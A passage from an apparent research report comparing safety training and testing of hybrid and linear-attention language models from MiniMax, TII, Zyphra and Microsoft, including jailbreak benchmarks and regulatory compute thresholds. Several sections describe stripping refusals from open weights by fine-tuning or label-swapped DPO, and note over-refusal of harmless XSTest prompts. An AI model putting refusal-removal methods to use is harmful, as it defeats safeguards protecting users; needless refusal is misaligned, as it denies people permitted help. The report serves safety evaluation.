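MiniMax built its safety prompts in three ways. It generated prompts for specific categories of harm, guided by existing classification standards and by experts. It gathered real users' questions from web documents. It also collected typical red-team attacks and had an early version of MiniMax-Text-01 write more prompts like them. The full collection has millions of prompts, on subjects ranging from programming to creative writing, but MiniMax doesn't say how many are safety prompts.

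The reward system scores each answer for correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, MiniMax followed Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model judges answers against written principles. The criteria cover safety, appropriate content and compliance with the law, though MiniMax doesn't specify which country's law. An early version of MiniMax-Text-01 judged the answers, using instructions that MiniMax had checked against human ratings. MiniMax also wrote helpfulness into the safety rules to avoid needless refusals.

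The judge was therefore a hybrid, whereas NVIDIA used a transformer to score Nemotron's answers. The difference probably matters little for short answers. A bigger concern is that early versions of the same model wrote attack prompts and judged answers. If the model didn't recognise some kind of harm, it might not write prompts about that harm or penalise answers containing it. The human ratings should have caught some of these gaps, but MiniMax doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people.

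### Training at 8,000 and a million tokens

MiniMax says that safety training ran through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, it sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the ones that scored best. It then used DPO, the method Enkrypt AI applied to Jamba, with the best answer to each prompt as the accepted response and the worst as the rejected one. The training alternated between short and very long texts:

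| Stage | Method | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning | 8,192 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, with half the prompts long | 1,032,192 |
| 3 | DPO | 8,192 |
| 4 | DPO, with long texts only | 1,032,192 |
| 5 | Online reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics | 8,192 |

In Stage 4, MiniMax trained on preferences between answers at about a million tokens, far beyond the length of the inputs NVIDIA used in reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Nano. If the long texts included harmful requests, this stage could have taught MiniMax-Text-01 to refuse them at such lengths. No other developer covered so far describes training that could do this. MiniMax doesn't say whether the texts included such requests, but the safety prompts it describes, such as users' questions and red-team attacks, sound mostly short, so MiniMax may have used them only in the other stages.

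### The in-house safety score

MiniMax tested the finished model on its own safety benchmark and reports these scores:

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 92.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o (May and August 2024) | 79.7 each |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 66.2 |

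*MiniMax-01* only outlines the test. The questions in MiniMax's in-house benchmarks come mainly from users of its chatbot, Hailuo AI. Many are in Mandarin and assume a Chinese cultural setting. MiniMax doesn't give the number of safety questions, the categories of harm or the scoring rules.

The size of the test matters most when scores are close. If the score is the percentage of safe answers, the two-point gap with the newer Claude model would be only about 1.2 standard errors on a 500-question test. The 16-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 would be about three standard errors with just 100 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

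MiniMax had other advantages, though. It chose the questions and had trained its model on its own idea of a safe answer. If the benchmark scored answers by similar standards, other companies' models could lose points for following different policies. A model can also score well by refusing too often, and MiniMax does not report how often its model refuses needlessly.

Still, a hybrid with ten full-attention layers comfortably beat two transformers, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. This is some evidence that linear attention doesn't by itself make a model comply with harmful requests, at least in ordinary chatbot use. MiniMax compared the hybrid with transformers on the same test and mentions no adaptation, so the finding for this benchmark is "run".

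The public benchmarks in the same report cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and long texts, and none measures harmful output. MiniMax writes that its safety training gives "robust protection against potential misuse", but it reports no attack success rate.

A tester could fairly easily turn one of MiniMax's long-context tests into a safety test. The model reads a conversation of up to a million tokens, with as many as 2,000 exchanges, and must repeat its answer to a request made a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. The tester could instead put an operator's rule at those points and end with a request that the model could only fulfill by breaking it. MiniMax-Text-01 did well on the original test in both English and Chinese, but that test measures retrieval rather than obedience.

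### M1: reasoning without a safety section

MiniMax released M1 in June 2025. It has the same size and layer pattern as MiniMax-Text-01, but it writes long chains of reasoning before answering, up to 80,000 tokens in the larger of its two versions.

*MiniMax-M1* doesn't say that the earlier safety work carries over. MiniMax trained what it calls its base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens of text, 70% of them science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning. The original model's main pre-training used about 11.4 trillion. If "base model" has its usual meaning, M1 began from a version of MiniMax-Text-01 that had no safety training. Even if MiniMax started from the finished model, that much new training could have eroded its refusals.

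The later stages don't mention safety either. MiniMax fine-tuned M1 on long worked answers in mathematics, coding, science, writing, question answering and conversation. The reinforcement learning data consisted of:

- nearly 50,000 mathematics problems
- about 53,000 logic puzzles
- 30,000 programming problems
- several thousand software engineering tasks
- 25,000 general tasks, including factual questions, instruction-following and creative writing

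For most of these tasks, a program checked the answer. For open-ended ones, a reward model scored M1's answer −1, 0 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. MiniMax doesn't mention a harmlessness score like the one it used five months earlier.

M1 may still have received some safety training, though this would have been a small part of its training at most. MiniMax drew the open-ended prompts from a large pool organised by its internal tagging system, and the tagged prompts for MiniMax-Text-01 had included safety-related ones. MiniMax's own models also wrote some of the reference answers. If one of those answers was a refusal, M1 could have learned to prefer refusing.

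M1's results table has 17 rows of scores, from competition mathematics to tool use, and none is for safety. MiniMax's model card for M1 also introduces the results in terms of software engineering, tool use and long contexts. This report therefore lists M1's safety tests as "undisclosed".

TAU-bench comes closest to testing harmlessness, because the model must act as a customer service agent and follow a company's policies. The version of M1 with a 40,000-token limit scored 60.0 on the airline tasks and 67.8 on the retail ones. After more reinforcement learning to extend the limit to 80,000 tokens, M1 scored 62.0 and 63.5. Longer training therefore didn't clearly help or harm its ability to follow rules, but following a shop's refund policy is very different from refusing a request for a weapon.

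This omission matters more for a reasoning model. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes signs that open-weight reasoning models were more vulnerable to harmful prompts and jailbreaks. The team also checked the models' reasoning separately from their answers. These general findings don't single out M1, so they are a reason to test it but not evidence that it fails.

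#### Training methods that needed changing

MiniMax does document two problems with reinforcement learning on its hybrid, both of which could affect safety training.

The first involved numerical precision. The software that generated M1's answers and the software that trained on them should have assigned the same probability to each token, but the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and M1's rewards stopped rising. MiniMax traced the mismatch to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer at higher precision raised the correlation to about 0.99. The problem hadn't appeared in smaller dense models with ordinary attention, but M1 is also much larger and uses a mixture of experts, so linear attention may not have been the cause.

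The other problem was with clipping, a standard safeguard against overly large updates that limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is 1.2 and a useful token's probability rises from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2 and the usual method stops learning from that token. It still learns from a token that rises from 80% to 90%, because that ratio is 1.125. In M1, clipping excluded rare words such as "However" and "Wait" from the updates, though these often mark the point where a model reconsiders. MiniMax found the effect especially strong in its hybrid and wrote a new algorithm, CISPO, which caps the weight of such tokens instead of dropping them.

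CISPO also beat the standard methods on a Qwen transformer, so clipping isn't purely a hybrid problem. But a refusal can also begin with an unlikely word, so a developer who reuses a transformer's training recipe for safety might get weaker refusals from a hybrid without knowing why, a possibility MiniMax didn't test.

### Outside tests

Concordia AI's monitoring platform provides outside evidence on MiniMax's models, though this evidence doesn't name either hybrid. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform tracked models from 15 developers for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It tested both dangerous knowledge and skills and the models' safeguards, the latter with tests such as StrongReject, which uses 31 jailbreak methods.

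Over the year to autumn 2025, the risk scores for MiniMax's models rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical categories. MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 both came out in that period, so the trend probably includes them, but the summary gives no scores for either. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen followed the same pattern, so the hybrid design is unlikely to explain it.

The summary also reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. If Concordia ran that test on MiniMax's models, at least one of them scored 80 or lower. Only 40% of all the models scored above 80.

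Other outside reviews covered different models or companies. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes Holistic AI's red-teaming of MiniMax's next model, M2, which is a full transformer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* graded seven companies, including the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, but not MiniMax. MiniMax has made international commitments on severe risks, but the published results for MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 include no tests for dangerous capabilities.

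### Why M2 went back to full attention

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. IBM made a similar change with Granite 4.1 six months later. So many people asked about MiniMax's decision that M2's pre-training lead, Haohai Sun, explained it publicly in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main reason was that benchmarks had failed to reveal the hybrid's weaknesses. MiniMax (2025), in the Hugging Face version of its post, recalls that MiniMax-Text-01's design looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several separate facts to reach an answer. MiniMax then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the company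 couldn't tell whether those tests would still predict performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

MiniMax also had practical reasons. Linear attention had less mature software and was far more sensitive to numerical precision. Techniques that make transformers run more efficiently, such as reusing stored computations from earlier in a conversation, still needed to be adapted for it.

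These reasons concerned capability, cost and the difficulty of measurement, not safety. MiniMax didn't report that its hybrids refused less often or were easier to jailbreak, and the post doesn't discuss harmful output.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) adds figures from a related experiment. MiniMax took M2's design and limited some of the attention to a sliding window of recent text, then continued the pre-training:

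| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English from a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A developer who ran only the first three tests would have seen no difference. These figures don't measure lightning attention, because a sliding window cuts off older text completely instead of compressing it. MiniMax gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit itself.

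The experience still matters for safety testing, because a hybrid with weak multi-hop reasoning could refuse every one-line request in a content-safety benchmark and yet break an operator's rule that takes several steps to apply. For example, an operator might ban discussion of any product on a recall list that appears 50 pages later, and a user might ask about one of the products by its nickname. The model would have to connect the ban, the list and the nickname to comply. MiniMax does not report testing such a case, so this failure is plausible but not observed.

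### M3: sparse attention, not a hybrid

MiniMax did not return to linear attention in M3, its 2026 model. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses a new mechanism called MiniMax Sparse Attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

Sparse attention saves computation by reading less of the text at each step. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small scoring network picks 16 blocks for each group of attention heads, always including the most recent block, and ordinary softmax attention reads only those. Each group reads at most 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. In a 109-billion-parameter test model, this method performed about as well as full attention and used 28.4 times less attention computation per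 token at a million tokens.

M3 is therefore not a hybrid, because its older tokens remain available for lookup. It could still miss an early safety instruction if the scoring network didn't select the block containing it. Lai and colleagues observed that nearly every token selects one particular early block, which might help keep an opening instruction accessible. However, transformers often direct attention to the start of a text regardless of its content, so frequent selection doesn't show that the model is following the instruction.

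MiniMax may yet return to recurrent layers. When it explained M2, it said it was still working on efficient attention and expected the benefits to grow as texts get longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already combines the two approaches, with one sparse attention layer after every three recurrent ones.

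## Falcon-H1, Zamba and Samba: what smaller open releases report

MiniMax's hybrids have 456 billion parameters and need a server with several accelerators. Most of the hybrids from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Zyphra and Microsoft fit on one graphics card, and the smallest could run on a phone. Someone who runs a model on their own device often has no guard model and no company checking for misuse, so the refusals the developer trained into the weights may be the only safeguard.

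### Falcon-H1R: safety scores on 81,970 prompts

TII released Falcon-H1 in six versions, with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Its technical report, *Falcon-H1* (2025), presents the family as suitable for anything from small devices to large-scale systems, in 18 languages. The abstract and introduction promote the models' reasoning, mathematics and long-context abilities but don't mention safety. TII published detailed safety scores for a successor, Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2026.

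TII built Falcon-H1R by fine-tuning the 7B base model on 3.1 million examples, mostly long worked solutions, and then applying reinforcement learning. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the examples included safety data. The team groups this data under "Other" with chat, instruction-following and tool use, so its share is unclear. The team removed examples without reasoning, so the safety examples presumably contain reasoning about the request before the refusal.

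One change to the training method may have reduced the influence of refusals. The team split each batch of examples between groups of chips. Normally each group averages the model's error over its own tokens, and every group's average then counts equally. If one group has 1,000 tokens and another has 30,000, each token in the first counts 30 times as much. Chaabane and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens instead:

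L_r = R × (sum of errors in group r) / (number of tokens in all groups)

Here L_r is the error that group r contributes to training, and R is the number of groups. This rule counts every token equally, which raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by 4–10%. But it also gives less weight to short examples such as refusals, which are usually much shorter than proofs.

TII tested the finished model on 18 sets of prompts from five published collections. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, graded the reasoning alone, the final answer alone, and the two together. The table gives the percentage of responses classified as safe on eight of the sets and overall.

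| Test | Prompts | Reasoning only | Reasoning and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, plain questions | 14,763 | 90.92 | 97.7 | 97.72 |
| ALERT, adversarial | 30,966 | 92.44 | 98.15 | 98.19 |
| SALAD-Bench, basic set | 21,318 | 93.29 | 98.6 | 98.58 |
| SALAD-Bench, with attacks | 5,000 | 95.13 | 97.86 | 97.86 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 96.1 | 98.51 | 98.31 |
| CatHarmfulQA | 550 | 82.16 | 97.82 | 98.0 |
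| XSTest | 450 | 87.07 | 96.44 | 98.0 |
| JailbreakBench, jailbreak prompts | 50 | 80 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| All 18 sets, weighted by size | 81,970 | 92.60 | 98.18 | 98.19 |

TII has published scores on more safety tests for a hybrid than any other developer covered so far. It also names its grader and gives the number of prompts, both of which IBM's Granite cards omit. It describes no changes for the Mamba layers, so the finding is "run". The scores can't be compared directly with IBM's, even on SALAD-Bench, because a different grader could account for a gap of a point or two. TII also gives no scores for other models on these prompts.

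The overall score of 98.19% depends mostly on plain questions and large sets. ALERT and the basic SALAD-Bench set make up 82% of the prompts, while the 50 jailbreak prompts make up 0.06%. If Falcon-H1R had failed all 50, the overall score would have dropped only to 98.13%.

Those 50 prompts produced the worst result, with five unsafe answers. With so small a sample, the true rate of safe answers to such prompts could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. JailbreakBench also has a collection of attacks developed on transformers. TII doesn't describe optimising any attack on Falcon-H1R, so the model could be weaker against attacks designed for it.

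XSTest is poorly suited to this kind of grading. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are harmless but alarmingly worded, in order to catch needless refusals. Llama Guard checks only whether a response is unsafe, so a model that refused all 450 would score 100%. Chaabane and colleagues describe Falcon-H1R as analysing XSTest's scenarios and then declining to help, which would be the wrong response to the 250 harmless prompts.

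#### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Llama Guard flagged about 6,100 of Falcon-H1R's reasoning traces but about 1,500 of its final answers. Chaabane and colleagues don't regard the difference as a safety failure, because they think a model has to reason about harmful content to understand why it should refuse, and this reasoning sets off the classifier.

That is plausible for many of the traces. A model does nothing wrong by writing "this person may want to poison someone". But a trace could also contain the method for making the poison, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases. Reading a few hundred flagged traces would give a rough idea of how common each is.

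The scores for reasoning and answer together are misleadingly high. If Llama Guard had failed every response that contained an unsafe part, the combined score could not have exceeded 92.60%, the score for reasoning alone. It was 98.18%, so Llama Guard must often have passed responses with unsafe reasoning because the answer was safe. On WildJailbreak, adding the reasoning raised the score slightly. The 92.60% figure is probably more relevant for a user who can read everything the model writes, although Llama Guard's false alarms may make it too low.

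In an appendix to the technical report, TII suggests that organisations may prefer to show users only the final answers. The model card, TII's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, doesn't repeat this advice or include safety scores, and one of its sample programs prints the reasoning next to the answer. A developer who works from the card could easily end up showing users the reasoning, which is the less safe part of the output.

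TII also released an Arabic branch of the family. According to *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, TII checked during training that improving long-context performance didn't harm core reasoning or factual accuracy. Refusals are worth checking too, since long-context training could also weaken them.

#### The licence

Falcon-H1R's licence allows commercial use. Users must follow an acceptable use policy, which TII can change at any time, as The Decoder reports.

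TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon Mamba 7B, a pure state-space model, has the same four prohibitions as its policy for Falcon 3. TII seems to reuse the wording, so Falcon-H1R's terms are probably similar. Users may not break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or defame and harass people. Neither policy mentions weapons or cyberattacks, though the ban on unlawful use would cover most of what people might do with them.

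A policy like this gives TII grounds to object to misuse but doesn't prevent it. Like AI21, TII can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Even large companies that host their models say little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies in 2023.

### Zamba: a warning on the base models only

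Zyphra built the first Zamba, a 7B base model, with seven researchers in about a month for roughly $200,000. It also released copies of the model saved every 2,500 training steps so that academics could study how it learned. *Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not safety.

Zyphra's *Model Card for Zamba 7B* ends with a notice that Zamba is a base model and "therefore does not have any moderation mechanism". For the next generation, *Model Card for Zamba2-1.2B* and *Model Card for Zamba2-7B* add that the model may produce toxic or otherwise harmful language.

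Zyphra also released instruct versions of Zamba2, and their cards have no such notice. Zyphra's *Model Card for Zamba2-7B-Instruct* recommends the model for "a wide range of applications" and gives scores for instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge. It does not mention moderation, harmful output or safety tests, and neither do the cards for the 1.2B instruct model and the later *Zamba2-7B-Instruct-v2*.

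The word "therefore" in the notice makes this worse by presenting the lack of moderation as a consequence of being a base model, so a reader might assume that the instruct versions have some. Zyphra's description of their training gives little support for that assumption. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zyphra fine-tuned the models on about 4 million examples from public chat and instruction datasets. Zyphra then trained them with DPO, the method that Enkrypt AI applied to Jamba, on more than 200,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of the pairs came from UltraFeedback and two other public datasets. UltraFeedback's ratings cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness.

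Zyphra's instruct models probably do refuse some requests, because commercial chatbots wrote much of the public chat data and their refusals can end up in it. For the second version of the 7B model, Zyphra also used part of the preference data that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for Tülu 3, which may include safety examples. But any refusals learned this way would be a side effect, and none of the tests Zyphra reports for these models measures them. Glorioso and colleagues tested conversation quality with MT-Bench and instruction-following with IFEval, and the model cards for the 7B versions add only tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

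#### Why the notice is better than silence

The notice is only a sentence or two long, but a developer who reads it learns that the model has no safeguards and that a public app would need some. The instruct cards give the developer nothing to act on. Zyphra may have tested those models for safety and not published the results, good or bad, or it may not have tested them. A company with good results would have some reason to publish them, but small developers so often publish nothing on safety that their silence is weak evidence either way.

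Because Zyphra says plainly that its base model has no filter, others can check the claim and show that it is wrong if they find one. They can't do this when a model card makes no claim.

Despite the notice, this report classifies testing as "undisclosed" rather than "skipped" for both the base and instruct models, because Zyphra could have measured how toxic its base models were without adding any moderation.

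NVIDIA hosts the 7B instruct model on its website and provides some information missing from Zyphra's card. NVIDIA's *zamba2-7b-instruct* warns that the model may reproduce hate speech, sexually explicit material and other harmful content "despite our best efforts", but does not describe those efforts. It also says the model is ready for commercial use.

#### Limits on long conversations

Zyphra trained Zamba2 on texts of 4,096 tokens. Glorioso and colleagues found that the model still predicted the next token well on longer texts, but soon after the text passed that length, it could no longer retrieve a hidden passkey. The model could therefore keep writing fluently after losing access to an operator's rule from the start of the conversation. Adjusting the attention layers extended retrieval in the 7B model to about 17,000 tokens without further training.

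This is a documented weakness in retrieval, which any test of rule-following in long conversations would have to take into account.

### Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning: safety claims for a family

Microsoft's researchers presented *Samba* (2024) as a simple design for reading texts of unlimited length. They thank colleagues for help with post-training, so they evidently went beyond a base model, but this doesn't show whether the post-training addressed safety.

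A year later, Microsoft used a successor design, SambaY, in a product. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) describes it. The first half of the model is a Samba, with Mamba layers and sliding-window attention. A single full-attention layer then stores keys and values for the whole text, and later attention layers share that store instead of building their own. In the second half, "gated memory units" replace half of the layers that would have read from the store. These units take little compute and reuse the output of the last Mamba layer. Any exact lookup of an early instruction therefore depends on one set of stored keys and values.

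The researchers pre-trained a 3.8-billion-parameter version on 5 trillion tokens from the training data of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft transformer. They then used fine-tuning and DPO to produce Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, which Microsoft released in July 2025.

Microsoft released the model for commercial use. Its *Reasoning reimagined* recommends the model for mobile apps and devices with little memory, and calls it ready for "real world solutions". NVIDIA's *phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning* says the weights have an MIT licence, so companies can use them with almost no conditions.

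#### Whose results are they?

Microsoft says that the Phi family, including Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, has robust safety post-training. The methods it names are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward.

Accounts of this model only partly match that description. The SambaY researchers say that fine-tuning and DPO produced the reasoning model, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft left out the reinforcement learning step used for earlier versions. That step may have been for reasoning rather than safety, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Still, Microsoft doesn't make clear in its statement which of the three methods it applied to the hybrid.

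The DPO also seems to have had a purpose other than safety. In the copy of the model card that AlphaNeural hosts, Microsoft describes the preference data as correct and incorrect answers meant to improve reasoning. Training on such pairs teaches a model to get the right result, not to refuse. However, the fine-tuning data included some of the data Microsoft had used for the earlier Phi-4-mini-flash, and that portion could contain safety examples.

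The hybrid's card has a section on safety evaluation and red-teaming, which begins with the Phi-4 family as a whole. NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, the card for a transformer in the family, gives more detail about the testing. It reproduces Microsoft's account of red-teaming, simulated conversations with attackers, and safety benchmarks in several languages, all used on "Phi-4 models". None of these descriptions includes a score for the hybrid.

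Microsoft's data summary (Microsoft, 2025) also covers the hybrid and two related transformer models in one document. It gives April 29, 2025 as the release date for all three, but the hybrid came out more than two months later, so at least that entry was not written for the hybrid.

Safety training data can carry over from a transformer to a hybrid because both learn from the same text, but test results can't. Microsoft pre-trained the hybrid separately, so the two models have different weights. Even IBM's pairs of Granite models, which shared a training recipe, differed by up to 3 points on a safety benchmark. Microsoft then trained the hybrid further on mathematics, which could have weakened whatever refusals it had learned. The red-teaming of the transformers shows that Microsoft has a process for finding problems, but it doesn't show what that process would find in the hybrid.

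Developers who use the hybrid model Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning should probably assume that they have to test its safety themselves. NVIDIA's page *microsoft / phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning* states that the model is "designed and evaluated for math reasoning only", a narrower scope than Microsoft's marketing implies, and tells developers to evaluate its safety before use.

### Does a research release carry a lower duty to test?

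All three developers present their work partly as research and allow others to build products with it. The table includes monthly download counts where they exist. The counts come from different months and include automated downloads, so they don't measure how many people downloaded the models.

| Release | Licence | Safety tests | Finding | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R | TII's own, commercial use allowed | 18 prompt sets | Run | not given |
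| Zamba2 base models | Apache 2.0 | None reported, but a warning | Undisclosed | 3,179 (1.2B) |
| Zamba2 instruct models | Apache 2.0 | None reported, no warning | Undisclosed | 305,061 (1.2B) |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | MIT | Described for the Phi-4 family | Run for the family, on Microsoft's word | 27,800 |

Microsoft and TII also have company-wide frameworks for severe risks, but none of the tests in the table is a dangerous-capability test.

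#### The case for a lower duty

Small models can do less damage than large ones. Zamba2's largest version has 7.4 billion parameters, and Zyphra compared it with transformers of a similar size from Meta, Mistral and Google that were already public. An attacker who wanted a small model to write phishing emails could have used one of those, so withholding Zamba2 would hardly have slowed the attacker down.

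Zyphra was also short of people. If every open release required months of red-teaming, a team of seven might publish nothing, and outsiders would lose the checkpoints saved during training that make Zamba useful to science. Those outsiders include safety researchers, who need open hybrids to find out whether hybrid models fail in new ways.

#### The case against

Zyphra can't fix a fault for every user at once, as a company that hosts its model can, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and the Apache licence is irrevocable. A model with a serious fault that testing would have caught before release may therefore stay in use for years.

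The developers also invite that use. Zyphra released Zamba2-7B for "researchers, developers, and companies", and its licence lets them sell products based on it. Download counts suggest that many people use the smallest instruct model. Zyphra's *Zamba2-1.2B-instruct* had 305,061 downloads in a month, and DEV.co's *Zamba2-1.2B-instruct* page lists 407,900. Of the two 1.2B models, only the base model carries a warning, and it had about one-hundredth as many downloads. Other releases also had far fewer. TII's *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* had 691 downloads in a month, the second version of Zyphra's 7B instruct model had 97, and Microsoft's *Phi-4* page lists 27,800 for the reasoning hybrid.

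Small size can also make harmful answers harder to filter. Glorioso and colleagues compressed the 2.7B instruct model from 5.38 GB to 1.55 GB, small enough for many phones. An app that runs the model on a phone may have no room for a guard model, and its answers don't pass through a server that could filter them.

#### Where the arguments meet

The argument that a release adds little risk is strong for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose between models, but much weaker for ordinary harm. A teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm didn't choose the model behind it and can't switch to a safer one, so it makes no difference to them whether other models would have answered just as badly.

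How well the staffing argument holds depends on the test. A small team may lack the skills for expert red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests, but a content-safety benchmark takes little skill or computing time. Suppose Zyphra had given its 7B instruct model 5,000 harmful questions and allowed 500 tokens for each answer. At a modest 1,000 tokens per second, one chip would need about 42 minutes to generate the answers, and a public guard model could grade them in a similar time. By comparison, training the base model took 128 chips about 50 days, or roughly 150,000 chip-hours.

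It therefore seems reasonable to expect less safety testing and disclosure from a research release when the developer actually offers it for research. The first Zamba fits that description fairly well, as a base model released with training checkpoints and a warning. The research label doesn't excuse much once a developer has trained a model to chat, licensed it for commercial use and recommended it for products, as happened with Zyphra's instruct models, Microsoft's hybrid and Falcon-H1R. TII ran the inexpensive tests on Falcon-H1R and published the scores.

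## Dangerous-capability testing and the rules that would require it

TII's tests of Falcon-H1R measure how often the model gives an unsafe answer, not how much it could help someone make something like a biological weapon. The developers' documents described so far contain no dangerous-capability test of a hybrid. The main laws on the subject probably don't require such a test, at least for the hybrids whose training compute outsiders can estimate.

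### Willingness and ability

Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 questions about making nerve agents. An attacker then trains both models to stop refusing and asks the questions again. One now answers 10 correctly and the other answers 80. The second model is far more dangerous, but a refusal test would have scored both at 98%.

A refusal test can also overstate a model's danger. A model that answers every question about nerve agents, but always incorrectly, would score very badly without helping anyone make one. Jamba's CBRN scores and IBM's AttaQ release rule both depend on the models' tendency to produce harmful responses, so neither is evidence about what the models could do.

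To measure what a model can do, testers have to remove its refusals or get around them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the usual subjects of these tests as CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Amazon tested its Nova Premier model with a combination of automated tests and "uplift" studies, which generally compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Amazon also shared prompts and answers with outside assessors.

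#### Why public weights change the question

When a company runs a model on its own servers, an attacker has to get past the model's refusals, any guard model and any monitoring. Someone who has downloaded the weights can permanently remove the refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples.

There is no obvious reason to expect hybrids to be harder to retrain. Enkrypt AI made Jamba-1.5-Mini refuse more often using only its public weights and pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The same method should make the model refuse less if someone swaps the labels so that the harmful answer becomes the accepted one, and it doesn't require finding a weakness in the Mamba layers.

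A refusal score for an open-weight model therefore mostly describes how the model responds to ordinary users. For a determined attacker, the model's capabilities matter more. Even a capability test on the released weights may underestimate them, because an attacker could also fine-tune the model on specialist material.

The simplest capability tests are easy to run. One is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A base model can take it because choosing an answer doesn't require following instructions. NVIDIA already gave the base version of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* similar tests of general knowledge and science using the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that also includes WMDP, so a WMDP score would have taken little extra work. Uplift studies are harder to run because they need volunteers, experts and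 often months.

### Estimating training compute

Lawmakers mostly decide which models need extra scrutiny by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. For Nemotron 3 Ultra:

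6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares this with the largest hybrids from the three other developers for which the same calculation is possible. The last column uses the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 9B | 22 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
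| MiniMax-01 | 45.9B | 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 31% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 34B | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |

The Granite figure assumes that IBM trained H-Small on its whole collection of 22 trillion tokens once. MiniMax trained MiniMax-M1 on 7.5 trillion tokens beyond those used for its predecessor, which brings its total training compute to about 5.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or 52% of the European threshold.

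AI21 left Jamba's training compute out of its 2025 answers to the Transparency Index. With 94 billion active parameters, Jamba-1.5-Large would reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations at about 17.7 trillion training tokens.

#### How far off could the estimate be?

The estimate leaves out everything after pre-training, but according to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data also count. Ultra would need another 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the estimate, to reach the threshold, so it's worth checking whether these activities could make up the difference.

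Fine-tuning couldn't. From the batch sizes in NVIDIA's report, the main fine-tuning covered about 70 billion tokens, or 0.35% of the pre-training total.

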